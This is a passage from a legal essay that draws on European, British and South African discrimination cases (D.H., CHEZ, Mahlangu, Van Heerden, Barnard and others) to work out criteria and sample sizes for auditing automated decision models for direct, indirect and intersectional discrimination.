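Many of those who failed were already doing the higher job on temporary promotion, so the Home Office could have checked by comparing their work with that of colleagues who had passed.

### Roma children in Ostrava

In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights had already let statistics shift the burden of proof. Between 1996 and 1999, head teachers in the Czech town of Ostrava placed eighteen Roma children in special schools, which the law reserved for children with "mental deficiencies". They based the placements on psychological tests and had the parents' consent. The law did not mention ethnic origin, and all the children sat the same tests.

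The state had no official figures on pupils' ethnic origin, so the applicants relied on questionnaires to the heads of 8 special schools and 69 primary schools. Of the 1,360 pupils in special schools, 762 were Roma. Of all Roma pupils, 50.3 per cent were in special schools, compared with 1.8 per cent of other pupils, so a Roma child was about 27 times as likely to be in one.

The Czech gap looks far worse than the Home Office's because the Czech figure counts the bad outcome and the Home Office's counts the good one. In the Czech case, 49.7 per cent of Roma pupils and 98.2 per cent of other pupils had places in ordinary schools, a ratio of 0.51. That is a smaller gap than the 0.40 in *Essop*. An audit criterion that uses a ratio therefore has to specify which outcome to count.

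A panel of seven judges rejected the children's case in 2006 because it saw no concrete evidence that racial prejudice had led to the placements. The Grand Chamber, a larger panel that can rehear important cases, reversed this by thirteen votes to four. The court had said in 2001 that statistics alone could not reveal a discriminatory practice, but the Grand Chamber held that they are enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination if they appear "reliable and significant" on critical examination. The government must then show that the gap has objective causes unrelated to ethnic origin. The children did not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

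The government objected that the questionnaires recorded only the head teachers' opinions. The European Court of Human Rights conceded that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but the government had produced no others. It had also itself reported that Roma children made up 80 to 90 per cent of pupils in some special schools. With a gap this large, the head teachers could have misclassified many children without changing the conclusion. An auditor who guesses applicants' ethnic origin from their names has a similar problem, and can't rely on those guesses when the gap is small.

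The government then tried to justify the gap with the test results. The court declined to rule on whether the tests were scientifically valid, but it found at least "a danger that the tests were biased" and held that they therefore could not justify the gap. The Czech authorities had acknowledged that the tests were designed for the majority population, and that Roma children of average or above-average intelligence often ended up in special schools. The parents' consent did not justify the gap either. The parents had signed a pre-completed form that did not describe the alternatives, and the court held that nobody can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination.

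The court held that all eighteen children had necessarily suffered the same discrimination as the group, and it did not examine their individual cases, a step *Essop* would later require. The government maintained that the files proved learning difficulties in every child but one. Under Hale's approach, the government could at least have tried to show that a particular child would have gone to a special school whatever test was used.

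Two of the dissenting judges thought the ruling punished the Czech Republic for trying to educate Roma children. Judge Jungwiert pointed out that nearly all Roma children there attended school, unlike in much of Europe, and Judge Zupančič wrote that the country would have escaped blame by neglecting them. Their concern resembles Justice Côté's worry in *Kanyinda* that governments might decide to help nobody. But it doesn't rebut the evidence that the tests sent children to the wrong schools.

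### Treating different cases alike

The Roma children compared themselves with similar children who were not Roma. They did not argue that their situation was different and called for different treatment, although the same court had accepted such an argument in *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000). Iakovos Thlimmenos, the conscientious objector whom Greece barred from accountancy, was a Jehovah's Witness who had come second of sixty candidates in an exam for twelve posts. Greece argued that its ban on people convicted of serious crimes was neutral because it also excluded Orthodox and Catholic offenders.

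The court accepted that a state may keep some offenders out of accountancy. But a conviction for refusing to wear a uniform on religious grounds does not suggest dishonesty, and Thlimmenos had already served a prison sentence for it. Greek law gave the officials no discretion, so the court blamed the state for failing to write suitable exceptions into the rule.

Thlimmenos needed no statistics, because he complained that the rule ignored a difference that should have counted. A tester could look for this fault in a model that screens job applicants by submitting two applications that differ only in the reason for a conviction, fraud in one and conscientious objection in the other. The model would fail if it gave both the same score, although identical scores are a pass in an ordinary paired test. Someone has to decide beforehand which differences should count, and the court's phrase, "significantly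 different", is of little help.

### A score that nobody can explain

*Essop* and *D.H.* did not concern machine learning, but their reasoning does not depend on a person having written the test. Suppose an employer buys a model that scores written answers from staff who want promotion. In four successive rounds, about 45 per cent of candidates under 35 pass, compared with about 27 per cent of older candidates, and neither the employer nor the developer knows why. An older candidate who fails can point to the cut-off score, the gap between the groups and her own result, without having to explain how the model works. In *Fraser*, the Supreme Court of Canada took the same view of unexplained disparities.

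The employer then has to answer her claim. Because the Equality Act claim is against the employer, it cannot rely on the developer's secrecy about how the model works as a defence. It can show that she left half the questions blank, or it can justify the score. It may be able to justify the score without knowing what inside the model produces the gap, for example by comparing scores with later performance at work, provided that it has evidence about people with low scores as well as high ones. It would also have to consider whether another method would choose equally good managers with a smaller gap.

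A tester can also look for the cause by changing answers and scoring them again, as with part-time work in the Canadian example. If shorter sentences or older job titles lower the score, the employer can ask whether the job requires penalising them. Hale wrote that a wise employer monitors how its practices affect different groups and tries to modify any practice that causes a gap.

### When the gap is justified

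An unexplained gap is not unlawful in itself. Hale stressed that there is no shame in having to justify a practice, and the UK Supreme Court allowed one gap to remain in the same judgment. Mr Naeem, an imam, worked as a prison chaplain on a pay scale that rewarded length of service. The Prison Service had paid Muslim chaplains salaries only since 2002, so they had had less time to move up the scale. In 2011 they earned £31,847 on average, compared with £33,811 for Christian chaplains.

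An appeal tribunal had found no discrimination because it compared only chaplains who started in 2002 or later, and there was no gap among them. Hale held that the comparison must include everyone the pay scale affected. Auditors can make the same mistake by controlling for the factor under challenge. If a model rewards unbroken service, an auditor who compares only men and women with equal service will miss the effect on women.

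Naeem still lost because the employment tribunal had accepted that the Prison Service needed an orderly move to a shorter pay scale, which a government pay freeze had interrupted. Hale thought a tribunal should ask whether an employer in such a transition could close the gap sooner, for example by backdating the newer chaplains' service. But that was a question of fact, which an appeal court could not reopen, so the case gives only weak support to employers who leave a gap in place. A deployer who knows of a gap and is waiting for the developer's next version should expect to be asked whether it could close the gap sooner, and could meanwhile have a person review the candidates who narrowly fail.

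An audit criterion based on these cases would state how large and how persistent a gap must be before the deployer has to answer for it, what evidence counts as an adequate answer, and how long the deployer has to provide it. The model would fail if the deployer did not provide that evidence in time, but not for the gap alone.

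## Electricity meters in a Roma district: proxies and the line between direct and indirect discrimination

The Home Office in *Essop* could defend its exam by justifying it. EU law rarely allows that defence for direct discrimination, so the outcome of a case can depend on whether a rule that mentions no protected ground still discriminates directly. The leading judgment on this question concerns electricity meters in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ fixed the meters in Gizdova mahala, a district where most people were Roma, to concrete pylons six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at 1.70 metres, usually on the customer's own wall.

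Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, suspected that the electricity company CHEZ was overcharging her, but she could not read her meter to check. She could ask CHEZ to send a vehicle with a lifting platform, or pay for a second meter indoors. In 2008 she complained to Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission, which first found indirect discrimination and then, after a court annulled that decision, direct discrimination. CHEZ appealed, and a Sofia court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered them in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015).

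### A claimant who was not Roma

The Sofia court had assumed that Nikolova was Roma, but she told the CJEU that she was ethnically Bulgarian. She argued that her meter was out of reach because of her neighbours' ethnic origin. The judges held that her own ethnicity made no difference, because the directive prohibits discrimination on certain grounds and does not reserve its protection for particular groups. It therefore also covers people outside an ethnic group who suffer alongside its members.

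An audit that compares outcomes by ethnic group would miss the harm to her. It would count her among the ethnic Bulgarians, most of whom could read their meters, so her disadvantage would slightly narrow the measured gap between the groups. A tester who suspects that a model penalises a district therefore has to compare districts as well as ethnic groups.

### The signs of stereotyping

For direct discrimination, ethnic origin must have determined the decision, though other reasons may have played a part. The CJEU leaves the facts to national courts, so it listed the evidence that the Sofia court should weigh:

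- CHEZ put meters out of reach only in districts known to have a Roma majority, and did not dispute this.
- In other cases before the commission, it had asserted that mainly Roma people damaged meters and made illegal connections.
- When the Sofia court asked for proof of the tampering, CHEZ supplied none and called it common knowledge.
- The practice applied to every household, honest or not, and CHEZ had kept it up for many years. This suggested that the company saw all the residents as potential offenders.

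A defendant's refusal to disclose information can also count against it. If the evidence raised a presumption of discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that it had introduced the practice and was continuing it exclusively for reasons unrelated to ethnic origin. The same would apply to a company that bought a model in good faith and later had to explain why it was still using it.

The CJEU left open whether the case involved direct or indirect discrimination because that depended on the company's reasons. If these related to the ethnic origin of most residents, the discrimination was direct. If CHEZ had responded only to theft, and would have done the same in any district with as much of it, then location was an apparently neutral criterion. It still affected Roma customers far more than others, so using it was indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. Evidence of theft can help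 answer a claim of direct discrimination only by showing that ethnicity was not the reason, but it can be the first step in justifying the practice if the claim is of indirect discrimination.

### Justification from Bilka to CHEZ

The defence goes back to *Bilka* (1986). *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the court introduced indirect discrimination in that judgment. Bilka, a German department store, largely reserved its occupational pension for full-time staff, and most of its part-timers were women. It said it wanted fewer part-timers because they tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The court held that such a policy must meet a real need of the business, be suitable for meeting it, and be necessary. The EU wrote a similar formula into its directives from 2000. In *CHEZ* the court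 set out the test for the Sofia judges in more detail and added that they must apply it strictly where ethnic origin is concerned.

1. The aim must be legitimate. Preventing fraud, protecting people from dangerous connections and securing the electricity supply all qualified.
2. The defendant must prove that the problem exists. CHEZ had to show how much tampering there had been, and why a serious risk remained so long afterwards.
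3. The measure must be suitable. Putting meters out of reach probably did reduce tampering.
4. It must be necessary, which it is not if a less harmful method would work. The commission reported that other electricity companies had returned their meters to normal height and were using other techniques. The Sofia court had read about meters that a company can read remotely and that alert it to tampering.
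5. The harm must not be out of proportion to the aim, even if no other method works. Most residents had done nothing wrong, yet they could not monitor their consumption and had to live with a measure that insulted them.

The CJEU thought the practice appeared to fail the last step, but left the decision to the Sofia court. Before that court ruled, CHEZ agreed with a Bulgarian legal organisation to lower the meters to an acceptable height, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, an account from the claimant's side.

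Developers often defend a feature by showing that it makes a model more accurate. Under this test, accuracy mainly helps with the third step. A postcode may well predict unpaid bills, but something less harmful might predict them too, and the gain in accuracy might not justify the harm to residents.

This test does not apply to direct discrimination. For ethnic origin, the directive's only exceptions are genuine occupational requirements and positive action, which European courts allow within limits. For age, EU law also lets states permit direct discrimination that serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

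### A swimming pool in Eastleigh

Whether CHEZ's use of its meters was direct or indirect discrimination depended on the company's reasons, but a criterion can also be directly discriminatory whatever the reasons for choosing it. The standard British example is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided by three votes to two. Mr and Mrs James, both aged 61, went to a council swimming pool that admitted people of state pension age free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Mrs James got in free and Mr James paid 75 pence. The council wanted to help people on low incomes and had no wish to favour women. The majority still found direct discrimination, because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

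Pension age mattered because the law defined it by sex, so everyone aged 60 to 64 who paid was a man. Across all swimmers, the correlation between sex and having reached pension age would still have looked weak, since a woman of 59 and a man of 64 both paid, and at 70 neither did.

Pregnancy is the usual EU example of a criterion inseparable from a protected ground. Most women who apply for a job are not pregnant, but an employer who rejects pregnant applicants rejects only women, and the CJEU treats this as direct sex discrimination. A rule against part-time work is different because it also burdens some men. As a rough guide, a criterion is inseparable from a protected ground if everyone it burdens belongs to the protected group, even if it spares most of the group's members. The meters in Dupnitsa would not meet that description, since they also burdened Nikolova, who is not Roma.

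### Can an algorithm discriminate directly?

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that some systems discriminate directly, in law and in principle, although most lawyers who write about algorithmic bias treat it as indirect discrimination. On the reasoning in *James*, a system discriminates directly if it relies on a criterion that is inseparable from a protected ground, even if nobody chose or noticed that criterion. Amazon's abandoned CV tool fits this argument, since it also reportedly marked down graduates of two women's colleges. A manager who threw out their CVs would have no general defence of justification. If the law classed the tool's behaviour as indirect discrimination, the company could gain that defence by automating the decision.

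Direct discrimination does not require an intention to discriminate, which also supports their argument. Weerts and colleagues point out that it therefore covers more conduct than disparate treatment, its nearest American equivalent, which does require intent.

The case for treating most algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination is that models rarely learn features exclusive to one group, such as attendance at a women's college. They usually learn features such as employment gaps, commuting distance and writing style, which burden people in every group, though unequally. If any feature that correlated with a protected ground counted as direct discrimination, the height rule in *Kalliri* and the pension rule in *Bilka* would become direct too, and employers could not defend even a qualification that the job needs. *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination* (Xenidis, 2021) identifies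 another difficulty, which is that courts look for a causal link between the treatment and the protected ground, while machine learning works with statistical correlations. Indirect discrimination is also easier to prove from outside, since outcomes can be enough, as in *Essop*. A Dutch equality body relied on indirect discrimination when it ruled on Facebook's job adverts.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Adams-Prassl and colleagues do not claim that all biased algorithms discriminate directly. The dispute is over models that combine many weak signals. Suppose a model has no access to applicants' sex but can infer it correctly for 95 per cent of them from their hobbies, vocabulary and employment history, and then lowers the scores of those it classifies as women. Some men lose out as well, so the criterion is not strictly inseparable from sex. British judges have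 sometimes insisted on strict inseparability. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a bakery refused to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage, and the UK Supreme Court found no direct discrimination by sexual orientation, because people of any orientation may support it.

But the misclassified men do not rule out direct discrimination. They are in Nikolova's position, and the CJEU allowed that a practice can be direct discrimination even though it also affects people outside the group. If testers could show that the model lowers scores because of the sex it has inferred, direct discrimination would be the better description. A correlation would not be enough to show this, but testers could, for instance, find the part of the model that represents sex, alter only that part, and see whether the scores change.

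### Denmark's "non-Western" residents

The CJEU returned to the problem in December 2025, in a case about Danish public housing. The Danish law singles out neighbourhoods that have problems such as unemployment, crime and low income, and where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have exceeded 50 per cent of residents for five years. Australians and Americans count as Western, but a Danish citizen born in Denmark can count as a non-Western descendant. The law calls these neighbourhoods "transformation areas", having previously called them hard ghetto areas, and requires them to reduce their share of public family housing by 2030. Landlords have ended tenants' leases as a result.

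The CJEU's judgment in *Jyske Finans* (2017) supported Denmark's position. A lender had asked for extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because country of birth does not by itself determine ethnic origin. Denmark argued that its category also rested only on birthplace and citizenship, and that it covered 88 per cent of the world's population, who have no ethnicity in common (Math, 2026, *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*, a presentation for legal training).

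According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025), the judges accepted that one factor, such as nationality or birthplace, is not enough to establish ethnic origin. But a criterion may still be directly or inseparably linked to ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups. This makes it harder to disguise an ethnic criterion by using a very broad category. Courts may also look at the documents that preceded a law. Math quotes one from Denmark: "A parallel society has emerged among people of non-Western origin."

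The court compared residents of transformation areas with residents of neighbourhoods that had similar social problems but fewer non-Western residents. A greater risk of losing one's home can count as less favourable treatment even before any eviction. Stigmatising language in the law or its preparatory documents may also count.

If the discrimination was only indirect, Denmark could rely on social cohesion as its aim but would have to pursue it consistently. Denmark did not require similar plans for neighbourhoods that differed only in having fewer non-Western residents. The court also weighed this aim against the right to respect for the home. *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), describes losing a home as "a most extreme form of interference" with that right.

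The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had concluded that the law discriminated directly, but the judges left that finding to the Danish courts. On 23 November 2026 Denmark's Supreme Court ruled on the same criterion in a separate case, about the Nøjsomhed estate in Helsingør, where a housing association had told tenants on seven staircases in January 2020 that they would have to leave. The Supreme Court held that using the criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination, according to its notice, Højesteret's *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026). Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026) reported that the judges found nothing in the case to support the claim of indirect discrimination. The tenants' lawyer complained that the judges had read the law but not listened to the argument about how it works in reality.

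The CJEU's interpretation still binds national courts after the Danish ruling, but the ruling shows how much freedom that interpretation leaves them. Lawyers who had read the CJEU's remarks about preparatory documents and stigma could reasonably have expected the tenants to win. A developer who has only a model's outputs and some design notes is no better placed to predict how a court would rule.

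### Postcode, dialect and name

Suppose an electricity supplier uses a model to decide which new customers must pay a deposit. The model uses each customer's postcode, name and messages to the supplier, and the supplier says it is trying to avoid unpaid bills. For each of these inputs, a tester can look for evidence that its use is direct discrimination and for evidence that it is indirect discrimination.

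| Feature | Points towards direct discrimination | Points towards indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | The model demands more deposits in districts with an ethnic minority majority than in other districts with as many unpaid bills | Deposits follow unpaid bills equally closely everywhere, but more minority customers live where bills go unpaid |
| Dialect | The model penalises a dialect that mainly one ethnic minority uses, but not regional dialects equally far from the standard language | The model penalises all non-standard dialects alike, and minority customers use them more often |
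| Name | Changing only the name to one common in an ethnic minority leads to a deposit, but an equally rare majority name does not | The model penalises any name that was rare in its training data, and minority customers have more of those |

The postcode comparison follows the Danish case. Suppose about 6 per cent of bills go unpaid in each of 40 districts, and an ethnic minority forms the majority in 20 of them. If the model assigns a deposit to 30 per cent of customers in those 20 districts and 12 per cent in the others, unpaid bills do not explain the difference, and the supplier has to find out what does. The cause may be harmless, such as a larger share of first-time customers. Under *CHEZ*, the figures would help to raise a presumption of discrimination but would not prove it.

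If the rate is 30 per cent in all 40 districts, the supplier's reason looks genuine, and the question is then whether the practice is justified. The supplier would probably struggle with the fourth step, because it could ask customers for their own payment records instead of judging those who always pay by their neighbours' records.

Of the three features, a name is the hardest to defend, because it has no bearing on whether someone pays. A name can suggest language, religion and family origin together, which are among the factors the CJEU uses to define ethnic origin. This weakens any objection, based on *Jyske Finans*, that a name is only one factor. Penalising names from thirty countries equally would not help the supplier either, since a criterion can cover several ethnic groups and still be linked to ethnic origin.

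Besides the model's outputs, the evidence includes the supplier's instructions to the model, its emails with the developer and its reasons for choosing the training data. These correspond to CHEZ's remarks about Roma customers and to the Danish preparatory documents. An instruction to watch for "problem communities" would make a difference in outcomes between postcodes look much more like direct discrimination. The supplier should therefore keep these records and let an auditor see them, especially since refusing to disclose them could count against it in court.

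A behavioural requirement for this model could forbid any change in the deposit when only the name changes, with no exception for business reasons. For postcode and dialect, it could require the supplier to investigate a gap and apply the five steps to it. If the evidence pointed to ethnic origin as the reason, the supplier should instead stop using the feature, because the saving on unpaid bills would be no defence.

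## South Africa: unfair impact on domestic workers, and when different treatment is part of equality

South Africa's Constitution forbids only unfair discrimination. Section 9(3) lists race, gender, sex, social origin, disability, language, birth and other grounds, but a court may find that a rule discriminates on one of them and still uphold it if its effect is not unfair. Section 9(4) extends the prohibition to private persons, so a South African bank and a ministry that deployed the same model would both have to comply. Section 9(2), which opens with the words "Equality includes", authorises measures to advance people whom unfair discrimination has disadvantaged. Much of South African equality law depends on how much weight judges give those opening words.

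### The Harksen test

The Constitutional Court of South Africa set out its test for unfair discrimination in *Harksen v Lane* (1997), a case about bankruptcy. When one spouse became insolvent, the other spouse's property passed to a court official and then to the trustee collecting assets for the creditors. The solvent spouse could get it back by proving ownership. Parliament had introduced the rule in 1926, when traders commonly put property in their wives' names to avoid paying their debts. Mrs Harksen argued that the rule discriminated against solvent spouses because it did not apply to the property of children or others close to the insolvent person.

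The court asks up to four questions:

1. Does the rule treat people differently, and if so, is there a rational connection with a legitimate purpose? Without one, the rule fails immediately.
2. Is the difference discrimination? It is if it rests on a listed ground. An unlisted ground counts if it is based on characteristics that could be used to impair people's human dignity, or to harm them in a comparably serious way.
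3. Is the discrimination unfair? The court presumes so if the ground is listed, and the defender must then prove that it is fair. If the ground is unlisted, the claimant must prove unfairness.
4. If it is unfair, can the state justify it under the Constitution's general clause on limiting rights?

For the third question the court looks mainly at the effect on the claimant. It considers her position in society and whether people like her have been disadvantaged in the past; the purpose of the rule; and how badly the rule has affected her interests or dignity. It weighs these factors together, and may add others. Unlike the EU directives, the test gives MacKinnon's concern with hierarchy a definite place, in the first factor.

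Mrs Harksen lost at the third stage. The majority reasoned that solvent spouses were not a vulnerable group, that the rule protected creditors, and that any litigant might have to bear a burden like proving ownership. Mrs Harksen also had to prove unfairness, because the interim Constitution then in force did not list marital status as a prohibited ground of discrimination. The current Constitution does, so today the state would probably have to prove that the rule was fair. Justice O'Regan accepted the test but dissented on how the majority applied it.

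Library of Parliament (2013) reports that from 1999 Canadian claimants often had to show that a law impaired their human dignity, and that Canada's Supreme Court acknowledged in 2008 that parts of its approach had become a barrier for disadvantaged groups. In South Africa, dignity is one factor among several, and a claimant who relies on a listed ground starts with a presumption of unfairness in her favour.

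### Injury compensation for domestic workers

Ms Mahlangu had worked for the same family in Pretoria for 22 years when she drowned in their swimming pool in March 2012. She was reportedly partially blind and could not swim. Her daughter, who depended on her financially, asked the Department of Labour for compensation and learned that she would get none. The statute on compensating employees for injury or death at work excluded anyone employed in a private household. Such a worker's family could only sue the employer, and would have to prove fault.

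In *Mahlangu and Another v Minister of Labour and Others* (2020), the Constitutional Court of South Africa struck down the exclusion with effect from 27 April 1994, the day South Africa became a democracy. The government had conceded the case and offered no purpose for the exclusion. It said only that it had needed time to prepare for the extra claims, so the exclusion failed at the first stage. Acting Justice Victor, writing for seven of the ten judges, went on to the later stages to explain how grounds of discrimination combine.

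The statute excluded workers by occupation, which is not a listed ground of discrimination. But more than three-quarters of South Africa's domestic workers were women, and 91 per cent were Black, according to International Labour Organization figures the court cited. The exclusion therefore discriminated indirectly by race, sex and gender, and was presumed unfair. The Constitution forbids discrimination on "one or more grounds", which Victor read as anticipating combinations of grounds.

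Race or sex alone would have raised the presumption, but the combination made the discrimination look more serious. Apartheid's restrictions on movement had kept Black women out of most jobs and made them dependent on absent husbands or sons. Those who found domestic work had no minimum wage or unemployment insurance, and often spent more time with their employers' children than with their own. Comparing all women with all men would miss this history, because it would group Black women with the white women in whose homes many of them worked. The Canadian majority in *Kanyinda* relied more heavily on the combination of grounds, using it to identify who was harmed in the first place.

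Justice Jafta, dissenting, pointed out that the statute also excluded soldiers and police officers. Victor answered that those groups had their own compensation schemes, while domestic workers had none. Nobody disputed the demographic makeup of domestic workers, so *Mahlangu* gives little guidance on how much evidence a court would want if the figures were contested.

### What an intersectional audit costs

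The court only had to look at who does domestic work. A tester of a model's decisions usually has to detect a difference between rates, and checking each ground separately can miss it. Suppose a hiring model assesses 1,000 Black women, 1,000 Black men, 1,000 white women and 1,000 white men. It accepts 20 per cent of the Black women and of the white men, and 40 per cent of the Black men and of the white women. The acceptance rate is then 30 per cent for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, although Black women are half as likely to be accepted as Black men or white women.

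Finding such gaps takes a lot of data. Suppose the tester wants to tell a selection rate of 30 per cent from one of 27 per cent. She accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, in either direction, and wants to detect a real gap four times out of five (80 per cent power). If p and q are the two rates, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

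where 7.85 reflects the two error rates she has chosen. With p = 0.30 and q = 0.27, this gives 7.85 × 0.4071 / 0.0009, or about 3,550 people per group. If the subgroup makes up 2 per cent of applicants, she needs about 177,500 applicants to find 3,550 of its members.

She can reduce this by comparing the subgroup with all the other applicants instead of with a group of equal size. She then knows the rate for the others quite precisely, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the subgroup.

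| Selection rates | People per group, equal groups | Applicants needed, equal groups | Applicants needed, subgroup against everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 290 | 14,500 | 6,400 |
| 30% and 25% | 1,250 | 62,400 | 30,100 |
| 30% and 27% | 3,550 | 177,500 | 87,800 |

Most deployers have too few applicants for even the less demanding design. An employer with 2,000 applicants a year would have 40 from the subgroup, and could reliably notice a fall from 30 per cent only if it reached about 14 per cent or lower. If the tester checked twenty subgroups and tightened the threshold to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5 per cent, the figure of 3,550 would rise to about 6,760. The Home Office's psychologists avoided this problem in *Essop* by pooling all minority ethnic candidates. A developer is better placed than a deployer because it could combine results from many employers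 that use the same model.

Testers can also write their own applications, but these contain only the differences they thought to include. Changing the applicants' names, for example, would not have revealed the harm in *Mahlangu*. Following the court's approach may take less work. Testers would list what the model penalises, such as informal employment or missing payslips, and use labour statistics to see which groups that affects.

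### Van Heerden: a pension scheme that favoured newcomers

The leading judgment on different treatment meant to remedy past discrimination is *Minister of Finance and Other v Van Heerden* (2004), from South Africa's Constitutional Court. Frederik van Heerden sat for the National Party in the last apartheid parliament, which had no African members, and then in the first democratic one, from 1994 to 1999. Before the transition, his party had negotiated a separate pension fund for existing members of parliament. It was closed to newcomers and funded entirely with public money. An actuary calculated that its benefits were more than two and a half times as generous as the best terms in the fund that parliament later set up for everyone.

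Each member of the new fund paid in 7.5 per cent of salary. For the first five years the employer added 17 per cent for newcomers under 49, 20 per cent for older newcomers, and 10 per cent for those who already belonged to the old fund. From May 1999 it added 17 per cent for everyone. Van Heerden complained of unfair discrimination by race and political affiliation. The High Court agreed, presuming the scheme unfair and objecting that the state had not shown why it needed to give one group less to give the other more.

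The Constitutional Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Moseneke, writing for the majority, held that measures under section 9(2) are not exceptions to equality that the state has to excuse. He reasoned that the Constitution could not sensibly authorise redress and also presume it to be unfair. Such a presumption would have judges second-guessing the government's choice of how to repair the damage of apartheid, which remained after the discriminatory laws were repealed. He rejected the label "reverse discrimination" and declined to follow American law, which requires a racial classification to be necessary to a compelling state interest.

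A measure does have to qualify for this treatment, and Moseneke set three requirements.

- It must target people whom unfair discrimination has disadvantaged. A few undeserving beneficiaries do not matter if the "overwhelming majority" belong to such a group.
- It must be designed to protect or advance them. It has to be reasonably likely to do so, and it cannot be arbitrary or show "naked preference". The state does not have to prove that it was necessary, or that no gentler method existed.
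- It must promote the achievement of equality. This concerns the long-term effect on society as a whole, including those who lose by the measure. Some loss is inevitable, but the measure must not be an abuse of power or do such substantial and undue harm that it threatens the goal of a non-racial, non-sexist society.

A measure that meets all three requirements is not unfair discrimination. If a measure fails any of them and discriminates on a prohibited ground, courts apply the *Harksen* test.

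The pension scheme passed. It gave more to those with greater need, since newcomers had no old pension and the older newcomers had less time to build up a pension. It was temporary, and van Heerden's group remained better off despite it. About 15 of that group's 146 members had served too briefly to earn an old pension and had received only a lump sum, yet they also got the lower contribution. Moseneke held that a court should judge a scheme by its effect on most people, not by its hard cases.

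The judges disagreed about the first requirement. Justice Mokgoro counted 251 newcomers to the national legislature, of whom 53 were white and the other 79 per cent were Black. Some of the Black newcomers belonged to the coloured and Indian groups that could have sat in the old parliament. Moseneke still found an overwhelming majority, because he included people whom apartheid had excluded for their political beliefs. Mokgoro saw no evidence that this described most of the rest. She thought 79 per cent was too low for section 9(2) to apply, and upheld the scheme as fair under *Harksen* instead. No judge said what percentage would have been enough.

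### A fixed roster for insolvency work

In 2018 the court struck down a remedial policy that the Minister of Justice had written for appointing the provisional trustees who manage insolvent estates. White men dominated this occupation. Under the policy, an official called the Master would keep a list in four categories and appoint people from it in a fixed ratio, in alphabetical order.

| Category | Members | Appointments in every ten |
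|---|---|---|
| A | African, Coloured, Indian and Chinese women who were citizens before 27 April 1994 | 4 |
| B | African, Coloured, Indian and Chinese men who were citizens before that date | 3 |
| C | White women who were citizens before that date | 2 |
| D | White men, and everyone who became a citizen on or after that date | 1 |

If an estate was complex and the next person on the list was unsuitable, the Master could add a senior practitioner but could not pass over the unsuitable one.

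Seven of the ten judges rejected the policy in *Minister of Constitutional Development and Another v South African Restructuring and Insolvency Practitioners Association* (2018). Justice Jafta, for the majority, found that it left the Master no real discretion over most appointments. His main objection was to category D, in which a Black woman born in 1995 had to compete with white men for one appointment in ten, while a Black woman born in 1993 was in the most favoured category. The government gave no reason for the difference, which made it arbitrary. The citizenship cut-off date was also a poor proxy for disadvantage, since apartheid governments had stripped millions of Black people of their citizenship by assigning them to supposedly independent homelands.

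Jafta also held that the government had not shown that the policy was likely to advance equality. For example, the record did not make clear whether there would be one national list or several. He added that category D would entrench the dominance of white men, because they outnumbered everyone else in it. That is his weakest point, because the whole category received only a tenth of the appointments. His argument about young practitioners is better, and would have grown stronger every year as more people born after apartheid qualified.

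Justice Madlanga, with two colleagues, agreed that category D was unconstitutional as it applied to people who became citizens after the cut-off, but would have kept the rest. He argued that everyone on the list was qualified, so the Master needed little discretion, and that discretion might allow old preferences to return. The policy also covered only provisional appointments, and white practitioners still dominated the final ones. The Supreme Court of Appeal had condemned the roster as a rigid quota. Jafta did not base his decision on that, and Madlanga found it unnecessary to decide whether section 9(2) rules out quotas.

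### A police captain's promotion

A valid measure can still be misapplied. Captain Renate Barnard, a white police officer, applied for promotion in 2005 and 2006 and got the highest interview score both times. In 2006 a Black candidate, Captain Mogadima, scored about 7 per cent lower. The interview panel and the divisional commissioner both recommended Barnard, but the National Commissioner appointed nobody. He wrote that promoting her would not improve racial representation at that level, and that the post was not critical to the service.

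In *South African Police Service v Solidarity obo Barnard* (2014), the Constitutional Court ruled for the police. The Supreme Court of Appeal had presumed the commissioner's decision unfair under *Harksen*. Moseneke held that this was the wrong test, because Barnard accepted that the police service's equity plan was a valid remedial measure and objected only to how the commissioner had used it. He wrote that an official must at least apply a plan rationally and for its own purposes.

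The Employment Equity Act allows numerical targets but excludes quotas, and Moseneke distinguished the two on the ground that targets are more flexible. He thought the police had treated their numbers as targets. White women were already over-represented at that level, so the service must have appointed them despite the numbers, and it later promoted Barnard to lieutenant-colonel.

Justices Cameron and Froneman and Acting Justice Majiedt agreed with the result but wanted courts to ask whether the decision was fair. They argued that almost any decision that follows a target has some rational connection with it, so courts applying a rationality test could hardly ever catch an official who was treating targets as quotas. Their argument is the stronger one, because the commissioner also passed over Mogadima, whose promotion would have improved representation. The decision denied Barnard a promotion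 without giving one to anybody else, which is hard to reconcile with Fredman's view that taking a benefit from the better-off group redresses nothing.

The Mail & Guardian's *Justices fail to give a legal test for implementing equity fairly* (2014) mainly criticized the majority's silence on this, and the Helen Suzman Foundation's *Barnard Case* called the ruling a missed opportunity. Groenewald's *The Renate Barnard case* was more hopeful for future claimants, arguing that the ruling left open the possibility of challenging how employers apply their plans.

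### The argument from non-racialism

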